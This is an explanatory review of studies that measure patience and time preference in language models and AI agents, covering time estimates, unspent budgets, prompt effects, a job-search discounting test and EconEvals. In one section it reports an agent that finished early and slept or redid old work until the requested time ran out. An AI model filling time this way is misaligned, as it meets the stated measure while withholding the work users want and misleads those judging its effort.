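A separate test asked the agents how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the full session record, their estimates were close, and Sol's were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' by about 2.6. The agents had apparently relied on these cues rather than keeping track of time themselves. The edited records also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, which may account for some of the lost accuracy, and much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those questions, all three agents were off by a factor of 2 or less. Even so, removing time cues to simplify a task may accidentally give the agent a wrong horizon.

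The agents also forecast how long tasks would take when nobody requested a particular duration. Most forecasts were too high (83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's). The low estimates in BAGEN were mostly in tokens or other resources, whereas these were in minutes, which may explain the difference. To forecast minutes, an agent has to know how fast it works. If it judges the amount of work correctly but underestimates its speed, it will forecast too many minutes. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the same agent with the same preferences could give up too early under a time limit and run out of tokens under a token limit.

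Astra's results also show that an agent can work for close to a requested time even if it forecasts its own working time poorly. Astra's working time typically differed from the request by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts of its unprompted working time were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

### Filling the time without using it

An agent can end its run on time without working throughout. The researchers reviewed 158 of Astra's runs. In 14, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was nearly up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Astra was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end in only 11 of 49 on-time runs on tasks other than closed-book questions.

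Working time is a poor measure of patience if an agent can wait like this. An agent that sleeps for 50 minutes gets the same score as one that spends those minutes looking for a better answer. Astra was instructed to work for a full period, and it met the stated duration without doing what the user presumably wanted.

Extra time often didn't help. For all three agents, the score on nearly two thirds of tasks was the same for the longest time request as for the shortest, and it improved on only about a quarter. Stopping early on a finished task doesn't lower the score, so it isn't evidence of how an agent values the future. On a few tasks, stopping early did lower the score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour. An early stop needs explaining only on tasks like this one, where more work demonstrably improves the result.

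### Budgets that agents could see but didn't spend

Agents doing open-ended research should benefit from using their remaining time and budget, because a better experiment can usually improve a weak paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any time, and the researchers encouraged them to use what was left.

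One agent spent just over a third of the $3,000 budget and the other about 40%. Neither had produced a paper that met its own standard. The agents could use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The researchers who wrote the original papers also rejected both results.

The agents left money unspent even though they had access to figures for their remaining time and budget. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents didn't understand how much they could do within their limits, especially the time limit. Knowing that 100 hours remain doesn't help an agent much if it can't estimate how much research it can do in that time. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five.

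But the agents may also have run out of ideas. When reviews found basic flaws, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again, and an agent with no better plan has nothing to spend the money on. Impatience is a less likely explanation, because both agents kept working for days. One submitted its final draft with only two hours left but 59% of its money unspent, so a large unspent budget doesn't mean that an agent stopped early.

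The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one model or harness. Three runs are still too few to tell whether the agents misjudged their budget or ran out of ideas. Giving an agent a list of worthwhile experiments at the start, with the cost of each, would help distinguish the two. If the agent then spent the money, it had lacked a plan or an idea of what things cost. If it still stopped with most of the list untouched, neither a missing plan nor ignorance of costs would be enough to explain why.

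## When is a short-sighted action just obedience?

An agent can know how much time is left, plan well enough to use it, and still choose 6 points now over 10 points in three steps because its instructions called for that. This explanation matters especially for language models, because developers train them to follow prompts. Most prompts state or imply something about time, even when the writer didn't intend it.

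### How a prompt can make a model look impatient

The simplest case is a prompt that sets a short deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and also ran it without any deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time without a deadline, but never when the prompt gave a horizon of one, two or five years. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 88% to between 0% and 3%. Two prompts for the small model at the center of the study differed only in a 24-token sentence asking for the greatest benefit over eight months. Adding that sentence switched the model's choice from $500,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. An observer who didn't see the sentence would think the model had become extremely impatient.

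A prompt can also leave the period open, so that the model falls back on a habit, such as finishing quickly. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, found that when models could choose the number of steps, some submitted their results too early and others too late. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested agents with open-ended prompts, GPT-4.1-mini either finished quickly or kept working for the whole run. Training could plausibly create a habit of finishing quickly, for example by rewarding complete answers and penalizing long ones, but neither finding establishes where the habit comes from.

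Leaving the period open therefore doesn't make a prompt neutral. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents that weren't told the number of rounds acted as if they were mixing short-term and long-term play at random, and that the mixture depended heavily on the model. A model's average choice can also mislead. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Rios-Sialer and colleagues' ten-year option 62% of the time, but that figure mostly reflects the order of the options rather than moderate patience. The model chose the ten-year option 100% of the time when it came second in the prompt and 23% of the time when it came first.

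Finally, a model may answer as it expects a typical person, or the person in the prompt, to answer. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran the marshmallow test 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model's odds of claiming early in a given minute were 66 times higher when it played a child than when it played an adult, a far larger effect than the same team found in its study of eight models. When the prompt mentioned neither age nor a craving for sweets, nearly every run lasted to the end. The model was evidently able to wait, and it claimed early mainly when the prompt described someone who might do so.

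A model's imitation of a persona can be inaccurate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models answer a questionnaire about delayed money as a heroin user in treatment. Real heroin users in treatment discounted about twice as steeply as other people. But Qwen3-8B, when it reasoned step by step, chose the later payment on 22 of 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. In one variation it chose to receive $54 in 117 days rather than immediately. The ordinary version of the prompt also described a person, a 35-year-old with a stable job, so the Qwen3 models' low discount rates may partly reflect imitation of such a person.

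In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a survey participant. Both models were less patient than people, but they were more patient when prompted in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can talk about the future without a future tense and, according to some research, save and plan more. A model's own preference should not depend on the language of the question, so a natural explanation is that the models were imitating each language's speakers, although the translated prompts may have differed in other ways.

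### Stating the objective and checking competence

An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by varying whether the prompt states an objective and whether the agent has shown in a separate test that it can plan well enough for the task. In the choice between 6 and 10, the prompt could state the objective as "Score as many points as possible over the whole task; when they arrive doesn't matter," or it could explain the rules and leave the objective open. The table lists what each choice would mean.

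| | Competence shown | Competence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective stated** | Waiting shows obedience. Taking the 6 makes a time preference a serious explanation. | Waiting may be luck or a rule of thumb. Taking the 6 may be a planning error. |
| **Objective left open** | Either choice may reflect a preference, a habit or imitation. | Either choice may also reflect poor planning. |

Suppose a competent agent is given the stated objective and waits. Its own discount factor might be 1, or it might be 0.8, in which case it would take the 6 if it were free to choose. An obedient agent waits in both cases, so waiting doesn't show which it would prefer. The same limit applies to a study that had language models search for jobs, because its prompt gave them an objective.

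If this agent takes the 6 instead, it has failed to follow a clear instruction that it was able to follow. The cause could be a time preference strong enough to override the instruction, a belief that the task might end early, or a misreading of the prompt. The experimenter can at least rule out a random slip by repeating the choice with different payoffs. A discounting agent should start to wait once the later payoff is large enough, whereas random slips should not depend so sharply on the payoff.

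Without evidence that an agent can plan competently, we can't infer its patience from either choice. An agent that takes the 6 may not have looked far enough ahead to find the 10. An agent that waits may be picking the largest number in the prompt, and would do so even if the 10 arrived after the task ended. Many small models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study made that mistake, choosing money that could not arrive before the deadline.

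A perfect score may also not be enough to establish competence. The Claude models almost always chose the six-month option for horizons under ten years and switched to the larger sum at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a simple cutoff rule, partly because the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. But correct reasoning produces the same cutoff, since the larger sum takes exactly ten years to arrive. Varying that delivery date would show whether the models follow a fixed rule or understand the deadline.

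Leaving the objective open lets a competent agent act on its own preference. If it takes the 6, it may be discounting the future, finishing quickly out of habit, or choosing what it thinks most people would choose. If it waits, it may be patient, or training may have taught it to maximize any score it sees.

GPT-5.4 comes close to this situation. It handled the deadlines almost perfectly, so it could evidently relate a payoff to a date. With no deadline, it chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 62.5% of the time, and when the later payoff was $300,000, it always chose to wait. Someone who is indifferent at $100,000 discounts by about 18.5% a year, and someone who always waits for $300,000 discounts by less than 33%. These rates are reasonable estimates of how the model discounted in its choices, but they may not describe a time preference. The prompts put the model in roles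 such as the head of a household, and it may have considered what return a household could get by investing the $20,000.

Stating an objective makes clear what the agent is trying to do, but an obedient agent will then follow that objective rather than its own preference. If the objective is left open, the agent can act on its preference, but it is again unclear what the agent is trying to do.

### Asking models to be future-oriented

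*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an instruction about time moves a model's choices. The researchers gave 12 models eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 down the list. Each model gave the number of the first question where it preferred to wait. A model that waits for 20 cents rather than taking 19 has a discount factor of at least 0.95 for the three extra weeks. On the researchers' scale, the factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

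Mazyaki and colleagues told the model to be "future-oriented" in one version of the prompt and "present-oriented" in another. They subtracted the average discount factor under the present-oriented prompt from the average under the future-oriented one, and called the difference the *manipulability of time orientation*. Its maximum is 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near it. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

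The ten low scores don't show that those models had firm preferences. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, but the answers of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators. The study didn't test separately whether the models understood the list, so a low score could be a failure of competence. The instruction was also vague, because it named an attitude rather than something to maximize. Switching at 17 cents could reasonably count as future-oriented enough.

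The scores are good evidence of obedience in the two models that did respond. These models also chose patiently as a finance minister and favored earlier payments in a disaster scenario. Both were patient when the prompt told them to act as an AI agent, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that they had internalized a future orientation as AI decision makers. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because "act as an AI agent" is another role. The models may have given the answer expected of an AI assistant, just as they did for a finance minister.

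The researchers also asked several models to explain their answers. DeepSeek's model had switched at 14 cents and first explained that it "would prefer to wait" at that point. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no personal preferences and had "simulated what a likely human response would be". On a second attempt it switched at 16 cents and called both answers plausible for a human. Qwen's model also wrote that it had simulated a human pattern of choice, and Gemini described its answer as an illustration of a typical human response.

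These explanations are weak evidence that models imitate people. DeepSeek's model explained the same answer in two different ways, and a model that has learned to deny having preferences might give the second explanation no matter how it chose. The change from 14 to 16 cents is better evidence, but it suggests only that the model had no stable preference in this task. A more direct test would be to ask a model what most people would choose, ask it separately for its own choice, and check whether the two answers change together as the amounts and delays vary.

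### Changing only the objective in longer tasks

The list of payments involves almost no planning. Few experiments have changed only the wording of the objective in a task with many steps, and fewer still report the size of the effect. The clearest result comes from Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They had two copies of a model based on DeepSeek-R1 compete as sellers for up to 1,000 rounds. They prompted each seller to maximize its discounted profit, with a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0.

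The discount factor matters because undercutting a rival raises profit now but can start a price war. Suppose that each seller earns 10 a round while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts earns 15 once, and after that both earn 6 a round. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 6γ/(1 − γ), that is, γ ≥ 5/9 ≈ 0.56.

A seller with a factor of 0.95 should therefore keep its price high as long as its rival does, and a seller with a factor of 0 should undercut.

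The agents acted on the discount factors in their prompts. Over ten runs, two sellers with a factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. Two sellers with a factor of 0 settled at about the competitive price. When one seller had a factor of 0.95 and the other had 0, the average price was $1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. The sellers were all the same model with different numbers in the prompt, though an economist who saw only the prices might conclude that some were much less patient than others.

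Keppo and colleagues also checked the model's competence. When they supplied the formula for demand, it chose a price within 5% of the best one in at least 42 of 50 runs of each kind. Without the formula, it learned a monopolist's best price to within 1%. The low prices of the sellers with a factor of 0 are therefore best explained as obedience. The checks covered only one-off pricing and learning a single good price, not planning against a rival that might retaliate, so the evidence of competence is weaker for the sellers that kept their prices high.

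GPT-5-mini responded more strongly. Its prices were 57% above the competitive level when the prompt called for patience and 29% below it when the prompt called for myopia. If costs and demand were the same, those prices would be about $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, and $1.04, barely above the cost of $1.00. Neither price maximizes profit at any discount factor, so the model apparently followed the direction of the instruction without working out the best way to carry it out.

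Yao and colleagues varied the objective in a similar way in two games, one about sharing network capacity and one about choosing how much to produce. When the prompt asked for the best result "for THIS round only", agents settled on moves where none could gain by changing only its own. When it asked for the best total over all rounds, they changed their moves only slowly. Yao and colleagues don't report the size of this difference. Their strongest example of cooperation also used a prompt that explained the benefits of low bids and suggested a strategy, so the cooperation can't be attributed to the longer period alone.

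In another experiment, *CEO-Bench* (2026), a business simulation, shortened the task itself by telling agents to maximize their cash over 50 days, a tenth of the usual period. None of the models it evaluated finished with more cash than they started with. The shorter period required less foresight, but the models were still not competent enough for their choices to reveal anything about patience.

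In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a rising chance that each round would be the last. When that chance was 75%, Gemini always defected, which is sensible when few rounds are likely to remain. OpenAI's model always cooperated, but this isn't evidence of patience, because there was so little future to weigh.

Comparisons of this kind need care because changing how the ending is described can also change the expected number of rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) has one prompt with exactly 10 rounds and another with an 80% chance of continuing after each round, which gives five rounds on average. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids this problem by matching the expected number of rounds.

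Keppo and colleagues' method could also help with the central difficulty, because a prompt can state a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the prompt sets the factor at 0.87 in the choice between 6 and 10, waiting is worth 6.59, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly should wait. An agent that also applies its own discount factor of, say, 0.95 would value waiting at only 5.65 and take the 6. By varying the stated factor, an experimenter could find the point at which the agent switches, which should be 0.843 for an exactly obedient agent and about 0.888 for one that also applies its own factor of 0.95. Arithmetic errors could also shift this point, so the experimenter would have to ask the agent to calculate the value of waiting and check the answer. The test would still miss a time preference that the agent sets aside completely when given an objective.

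## What did the job-search test of language models measure?

An unemployed person who gets a job offer every day can take it or wait for a better one. The lowest acceptable offer depends partly on patience, because waiting means giving up income now for a chance at higher pay later. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, put language models in this position and calculated a discount factor from the offers they accepted. The factors averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model. With one step per day, even a factor of 0.8 makes a dollar in ten days worth only about 11 cents today.

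However, the prompt told the models to maximize their lifetime income. An agent following that instruction has no reason to discount later wages, except for the chance of dying before it receives them. Any further discounting departs from the instruction, so the low discount factors reflect either a preference strong enough to override the instruction or a failure to work out how to follow it.

### The search model

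The test uses a job-search model that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker gets a wage offer drawn at random from a distribution that the worker knows. A worker who accepts earns that wage every day from then on, while one who declines collects a benefit b and gets a new offer the next day. Cook and colleagues added a fixed probability p of dying each day and assumed that workers can't save and don't mind risk.

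The best strategy is to accept every offer above some cutoff, the *reservation wage*, and decline every offer below it. To find the cutoff, write δ = γ(1 − p) for the weight of tomorrow's income, which combines the discount factor γ with the chance of surviving. Accepting a wage w is then worth

w + δw + δ²w + … = w/(1 − δ).

Declining is worth the benefit today plus the discounted value of tomorrow's choice. At the reservation wage R, both are worth the same:

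R/(1 − δ) = b + δ × E[max(w′, R)]/(1 − δ).

Here w′ is tomorrow's offer and E stands for the average over possible offers. The larger of w′ and R appears because a worker who gets a bad offer tomorrow can decline again, and being free to decline is worth exactly as much as a job at R. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

R − b = δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w′ − R, 0)].

The left side is the income a worker gives up today by declining an offer of R. The right side is the average daily improvement from tomorrow's offer, multiplied by the total weight of all the days on which the worker would receive it. At δ = 0.98, that weight is 49.

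*BEACON* (2025) applies the same theory to deciding when to stop sampling answers from a language model. According to the paper, such cutoffs fall when searching takes more resources and rise when exceptionally good offers become more likely, but they don't depend on how many offers have already come.

An economist who knows the benefit, the distribution of offers and the risk of death can also solve the equation for δ using the cutoff R, then divide δ by 1 − p to get γ. Because γ is the only unknown in this calculation, anything else that changes the cutoff will look like a change in patience.

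### The prompts

The job-search test covered eight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, and three versions of Phi 4, two of them trained to reason at length. They came out between May 2024 and June 2025, and none is close to the most capable models of late 2026. Cook and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude so that others could reproduce the results.

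The baseline prompt described the job search, gave all the numbers and stated one offer. It included the sentence "Your objective is to maximize your lifetime income." The model had to answer yes or no and wasn't asked to show any working. In each experiment, Cook and colleagues fixed the benefit, the distribution of offers and the risk of death, then asked about a range of offers.

In early tests, many models recognized the problem as McCall's, so they might have recited a textbook answer instead of making a choice. Cook and colleagues therefore wrote two other versions with the same mathematics:

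- In the *market game*, the model sells a good with a reserve price of b. Its final score depends on the total it accumulates over the game.
- In the *asset game*, the model owns a financial instrument that pays a dividend of b. Buyers offer a regular payment for it, and the objective is to accumulate as much money as possible before the market collapses.

All three versions therefore count early and late income equally. However, only the job version explicitly states that an offer comes every day, which matters for the best choice. The other two state that the seller will be matched with other participants but not how often.

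### From yes and no to a discount factor

A model with a reservation wage should answer no to every offer below it and yes to every offer above it. Since the models made some mistakes, Cook and colleagues fitted a switching point with one acceptance rate below it and another above it. They considered the switching point usable if it met three conditions:

- Two acceptance rates described the answers better than a single rate, after a penalty for the added complexity.
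- The model accepted more often above the switching point than below it.
- The model made the wrong choice less than half the time on each side.

Any switching point that meets the last condition also meets the one before it. Cook and colleagues write that they added the last condition mostly as a matter of taste. That condition is still lenient, because a model could pass while accepting 40% of the offers below its supposed reservation wage.

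Even a usable switching point may not correspond to any discount factor. An agent with γ = 0, which cares only about today, accepts any wage above the benefit. Impatience can't explain accepting a wage below the benefit, because the agent could get more that same day by declining. If an agent declines offers that an income maximizer would accept, only a discount factor above 1 would fit its choices.

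Nearly all the models accepted some offers below the benefit. Gemma 3, the largest, almost always had a usable switching point, while Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost everything in the job version. The ordinary Phi 4 did better than its two reasoning versions, so size wasn't the only factor.

The regression sample sizes imply that a discount factor existed for about 81% of Gemma 3's usable switching points, but only 43% and 44% for the two reasoning versions of Phi 4. Many of the other switching points were below the benefit. The published averages leave these cases out, which probably makes the models look more patient than their full set of choices would.

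### Unstable factors

Even for one model and one version of the prompt, the implied discount factor typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The factor also depended heavily on the story. It was higher in the job version than in the asset game by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.24 for Gemma 3, but lower by 0.38 for Phi 4 and 0.52 for OLMo 2.

Cook and colleagues suggest that most models have low underlying patience, and that knowledge of McCall's model makes them more patient when they recognize the problem. This knowledge would have to make Phi 4 and OLMo 2 less patient. Cook and colleagues allow for other interpretations and say they never required the factor to be the same in all three versions.

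They also tried to change the models' patience directly by giving them personas, which described fictional people's occupations, ages and personalities. These had almost no effect. Differences between personas explained at most 6% of the variation in any model's results. For Gemma 3 they explained 1.3%, compared with about two thirds in a game about dividing money. As Cook and colleagues suggest, the personas may have conveyed too little about patience. Or the instruction to maximize income may have left little room for personality to affect the results, in which case the lack of an effect would be a sign that the models were following that instruction.

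*Control vectors* had a less consistent effect. A control vector is the difference between a model's internal states on pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words. Researchers add it to the model's states while the model chooses. Cook and colleagues made one vector for patience and one for risk tolerance. The risk vector moved Phi 4's implied factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. The two vectors didn't differ enough to show whether the models treated the problem as one of patience or risk.

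A control vector could change Phi 4's measured patience without changing its preferences. If the vector only made the model more reluctant to answer yes, the reservation wage would rise, and so would the patience calculated from it. In all three versions of the prompt, yes meant accepting the offer, so a general tendency to agree would look like impatience. A version in which yes means waiting would test for this.

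### What an income maximizer would do

Suppose offers follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, the benefit is 100, and the worker has a 98% chance of surviving each day. For an income maximizer, γ = 1 and δ = 0.98, so

R − 100 = 49 × E[max(w′ − R, 0)].

At R = 257, the average improvement is about 3.2. Multiplying that by 49 gives about 157, which matches the left side. The income maximizer therefore declines every offer below about 257, even though only about one offer in eight is that good.

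This is hard to work out without writing anything down. The equation has no simple solution, so one has to try different values of R, and calculating the average improvement requires a formula for the tail of the bell curve. An agent that can't do this might follow a rule of thumb such as "accept anything above average," which in this example earns about 91% of the best strategy's income.

Now suppose an economist sees an agent accept everything above 200 and assumes that it plans perfectly. With a cutoff at the mean, the average improvement is 0.399 standard deviations, or about 19.9. The equation becomes

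100 = δ/(1 − δ) × 19.9,

which gives δ ≈ 0.834 and γ ≈ 0.85. The agent has never weighed today's income against tomorrow's, but the calculation assigns it a discount factor anyway.

Changing the benefit reveals the mistake. A real discounter becomes choosier as the benefit rises, because waiting costs less. An agent following the rule of thumb ignores the benefit, so the economist has to assign that agent a different discount factor each time the benefit changes.

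| Benefit | Cutoff of an income maximizer | Cutoff of a real discounter with γ = 0.85 | Cutoff under the rule of thumb | Factor assigned to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 187 | 200 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 257 | 200 | 200 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 264 | 216 | 200 | 0.73 |

The models' results look more like those in the last column than like the results of a stable preference. In Cook and colleagues' regressions, a higher benefit went with a lower implied discount factor for four of the seven models with enough data, and had no clear effect for the other three. A higher average offer went with a higher implied factor for six of the seven. The rule of thumb predicts both effects, whereas a real discount factor shouldn't depend on the benefit or the average offer.

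The numbers in the prompt and the choice of story together explained 83% to 93% of the variation in each model's switching points. The models evidently responded to the offers systematically, but not with a constant discount factor.

The models probably didn't all follow this rule. It predicts that the implied factor falls when offers are more spread out, but the factor didn't clearly fall for any model. Gemma 3 also raised its cutoff when the benefit rose, and its implied factor hardly depended on the benefit or the average offer. Gemma 3 comes closest to having a real discount factor, although its implied factor was 0.26 lower in experiments where the benefit exceeded the average offer.

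An agent could also produce that kind of stability with a different rule of thumb, such as accepting any offer above the midpoint between the benefit and the average offer. In the example, the economist would assign this agent a factor of 0.51 at a benefit of 50, 0.49 at 100 and 0.43 at 150. These values are close enough to be mistaken for a preference with some noise. Varying the benefit therefore exposes rules that ignore it, but not every rule an agent might use instead of planning.

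### The risk of death

Varying the risk of death tests directly whether the models maximized income. The risk affects expected future income but not today's income from either choice, which makes it an exclusion restriction. A worker who is more likely to die soon gains less by waiting for a better wage. In the example, an income maximizer's cutoff falls from 271 to 216 as the daily risk of death rises from 1% to 10%.

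The models' cutoffs barely changed with the risk. Seven of the eight showed no clear effect, and OLMo 2's cutoff rose when it should have fallen. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about 3 per standard deviation of the risk. An income maximizer's cutoff would have dropped by more than that, unless the study varied the risk very little.

This doesn't rule out a strong time preference. An agent that cares little about the future has little reason to react when the future becomes less certain. Over the same range of risks, the cutoff falls from 192 to 180 for an agent with γ = 0.8, and only from 152 to 147 for one with γ = 0.5. So the flat response is good evidence that the models didn't follow the instruction, but only weak evidence about why. The effects of the benefit and the average offer are more useful for explaining why.

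The published discount factors may also include some of the risk of death, because Cook and colleagues use the same symbol for the factor before and after multiplying it by the chance of survival. If the averages are for the combined factor, the models were slightly more patient than they appear, but a risk of a few percent can't account for values between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Other explanations for low cutoffs

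A worker who expects fewer offers should also accept less. If offers came only one day in ten, the right side of the reservation-wage equation would shrink to a tenth of its size. An income maximizer in the example would then accept anything above about 199, and an economist who thought offers came daily would assign it a discount factor of 0.85. This could be one reason the job version, which promises an offer every day, made most of the models look more patient than the asset game did. It can't explain the results for Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which looked less patient in the job version.

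Risk aversion also lowers the cutoff, since an offer in hand is certain and the next one isn't. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found some risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. But only extreme risk aversion would matter much here. If an agent with γ = 1 values a wage by its logarithm, a common assumption about risk-averse people, it accepts offers above about 246 instead of 257. The job-search calculation would then estimate its γ as 0.99.

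Unlike the job-search prompt, Buchanan and Foster's prompts left the objective open, asking models to choose the investment they preferred, because the study was meant to measure a default preference. Even then, the strength of a model's preference could depend on an option's position in the list. Leaving the objective open in the job-search test would remove the conflict with the instruction, but the models would still have to plan.

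### How Cook and colleagues interpret the results

Cook and colleagues expected the models to be impatient. Developers train models to satisfy users, who usually want a direct answer with few follow-up questions, so models might learn to act quickly and decisively. This plausibly explains why they settle early, but a model with this habit might still choose a larger, later amount over a smaller, sooner one when a question states both.

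The paper argues that larger models often behave *as if* they followed coherent reservation-wage strategies, and that the discount factor summarizes this behavior. It doesn't claim that the models literally want anything. The abstract describes preferences in the job search as "more fragile" than those in the simpler games, and the paper concludes that coherence declines as tasks become more complex. An earlier version, listed under Cook (2025), warned that the answers "may not always be rationalizable."

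This is a reasonable description of enacted discounting. The problem is that the paper also calls the factor "patience" and tests whether it is a deep parameter, one that stays fixed when the economic details change. For most of the models, the paper's own regressions are evidence that it is not. Abels and colleagues, who cite the study as an example of estimating preferences from models' choices, warn in general terms that assuming perfect maximization can make systematic reasoning errors look like preferences.

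*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' answers to simple questions about delayed money didn't vary with the delay and the extra payment as ordinary discounting requires. So even a direct choice between two dated payments, which takes little planning, might not produce a stable discount factor. The complexity of the job search is therefore probably not the only reason its discount factors were unstable.

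### Later studies

No one seems to have repeated the job-search test on newer models. Work on other tasks suggests that weaker models may settle early because they lack skill. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over supply contracts. The weakest group reached agreement after 2.75 rounds on average and captured 91.0% of the possible gains, while the strongest group took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9%. Someone who treated early agreement as impatience would conclude that the weaker models cared less about the future. But longer bargaining isn't always better, since the theoretical benchmark took only 1.25 rounds.

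*Bellman Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a planning problem. It found that a solver using the probabilities stated by language-model agents makes better decisions than the agents do, so the agents' beliefs were good enough to support better choices. Similarly, a model could read the distribution of wages correctly but be unable to calculate a reservation wage from it.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to the job-search study, estimates patience from language models' financial advice. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts about their spending and investments. They simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their lives, then looked for the preferences that would make a perfect planner save and invest in a similar way. The best-fitting annual discount factor was 1.034, meaning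 income a year from now would count for slightly *more* than income today. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results, at 1.054 and 1.032.

These models look extremely patient, whereas the ones in the job search looked extremely impatient. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and advice to someone else needn't reflect an adviser's own preferences. GPT-5.2 might also have deliberately recommended saving too much, since people often fall short of the targets they are given. But rules of thumb probably explain part of the result again. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of a person's assets, a limit financial advisers commonly use. A perfect planner in the fitted model would almost always withdraw more.

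The advice also contained a pattern that patience can't explain. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income fell, even when they had enough savings to avoid the cut. A patient planner would have used the savings to keep spending steady.

Choukhmane and colleagues then replaced the users' prompts with a structured one that gave all the relevant figures and referred to life-cycle planning. The advice relied less on round numbers, and spending became steadier. The estimated discount factor fell from an implausible value to an ordinary 0.99, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The new prompt changed both the information and the stated task, so it's unclear which mattered more.

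## How can competence be measured and held fixed?

The job-search study had no separate test of whether its models could work out a good reservation wage, so it's unclear how much of their apparent impatience came from bad planning. An experimenter can deal with this problem by measuring competence separately, by asking questions that need no planning, or by changing the preference inside a single model while keeping its planning skill the same.

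### A separate score for competence

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, designed what they call *litmus tests*, which measure how a language model trades off two goals when neither answer is wrong. Each test produces three scores:

- The *litmus score* measures the tendency itself, such as how patient the choices are.
- The *reliability score* measures how consistent the choices are with one another.
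- The *competency score* measures how well the model does on the same or a very similar task when the prompt gives it a single stated objective.

In the patience test, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and another amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. Fish and colleagues asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best fits the choices. A consistent chooser with a rate of 5% would take the $100 if the amount available in a year was below about $105 and wait if it was above. The reliability score is 1 when all the choices fit a single rate in this way, and it falls as they depart from that pattern.

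To measure competence, Fish and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that the user wants decisions consistent with a particular interest rate. At 10%, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $110.52 in a year. The model has to choose between $100 now and $109, $110, $111 or $112 in a year, so a rough estimate isn't good enough.

The latest version of the study, from February 2026, covers 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Their implied rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4% a year, or yearly discount factors of roughly 0.96 to 0.9. Competency scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 and reliability scores from 0.75 to 0.98, with newer models tending to be more reliable. The table shows seven of the models.

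| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | not tested | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

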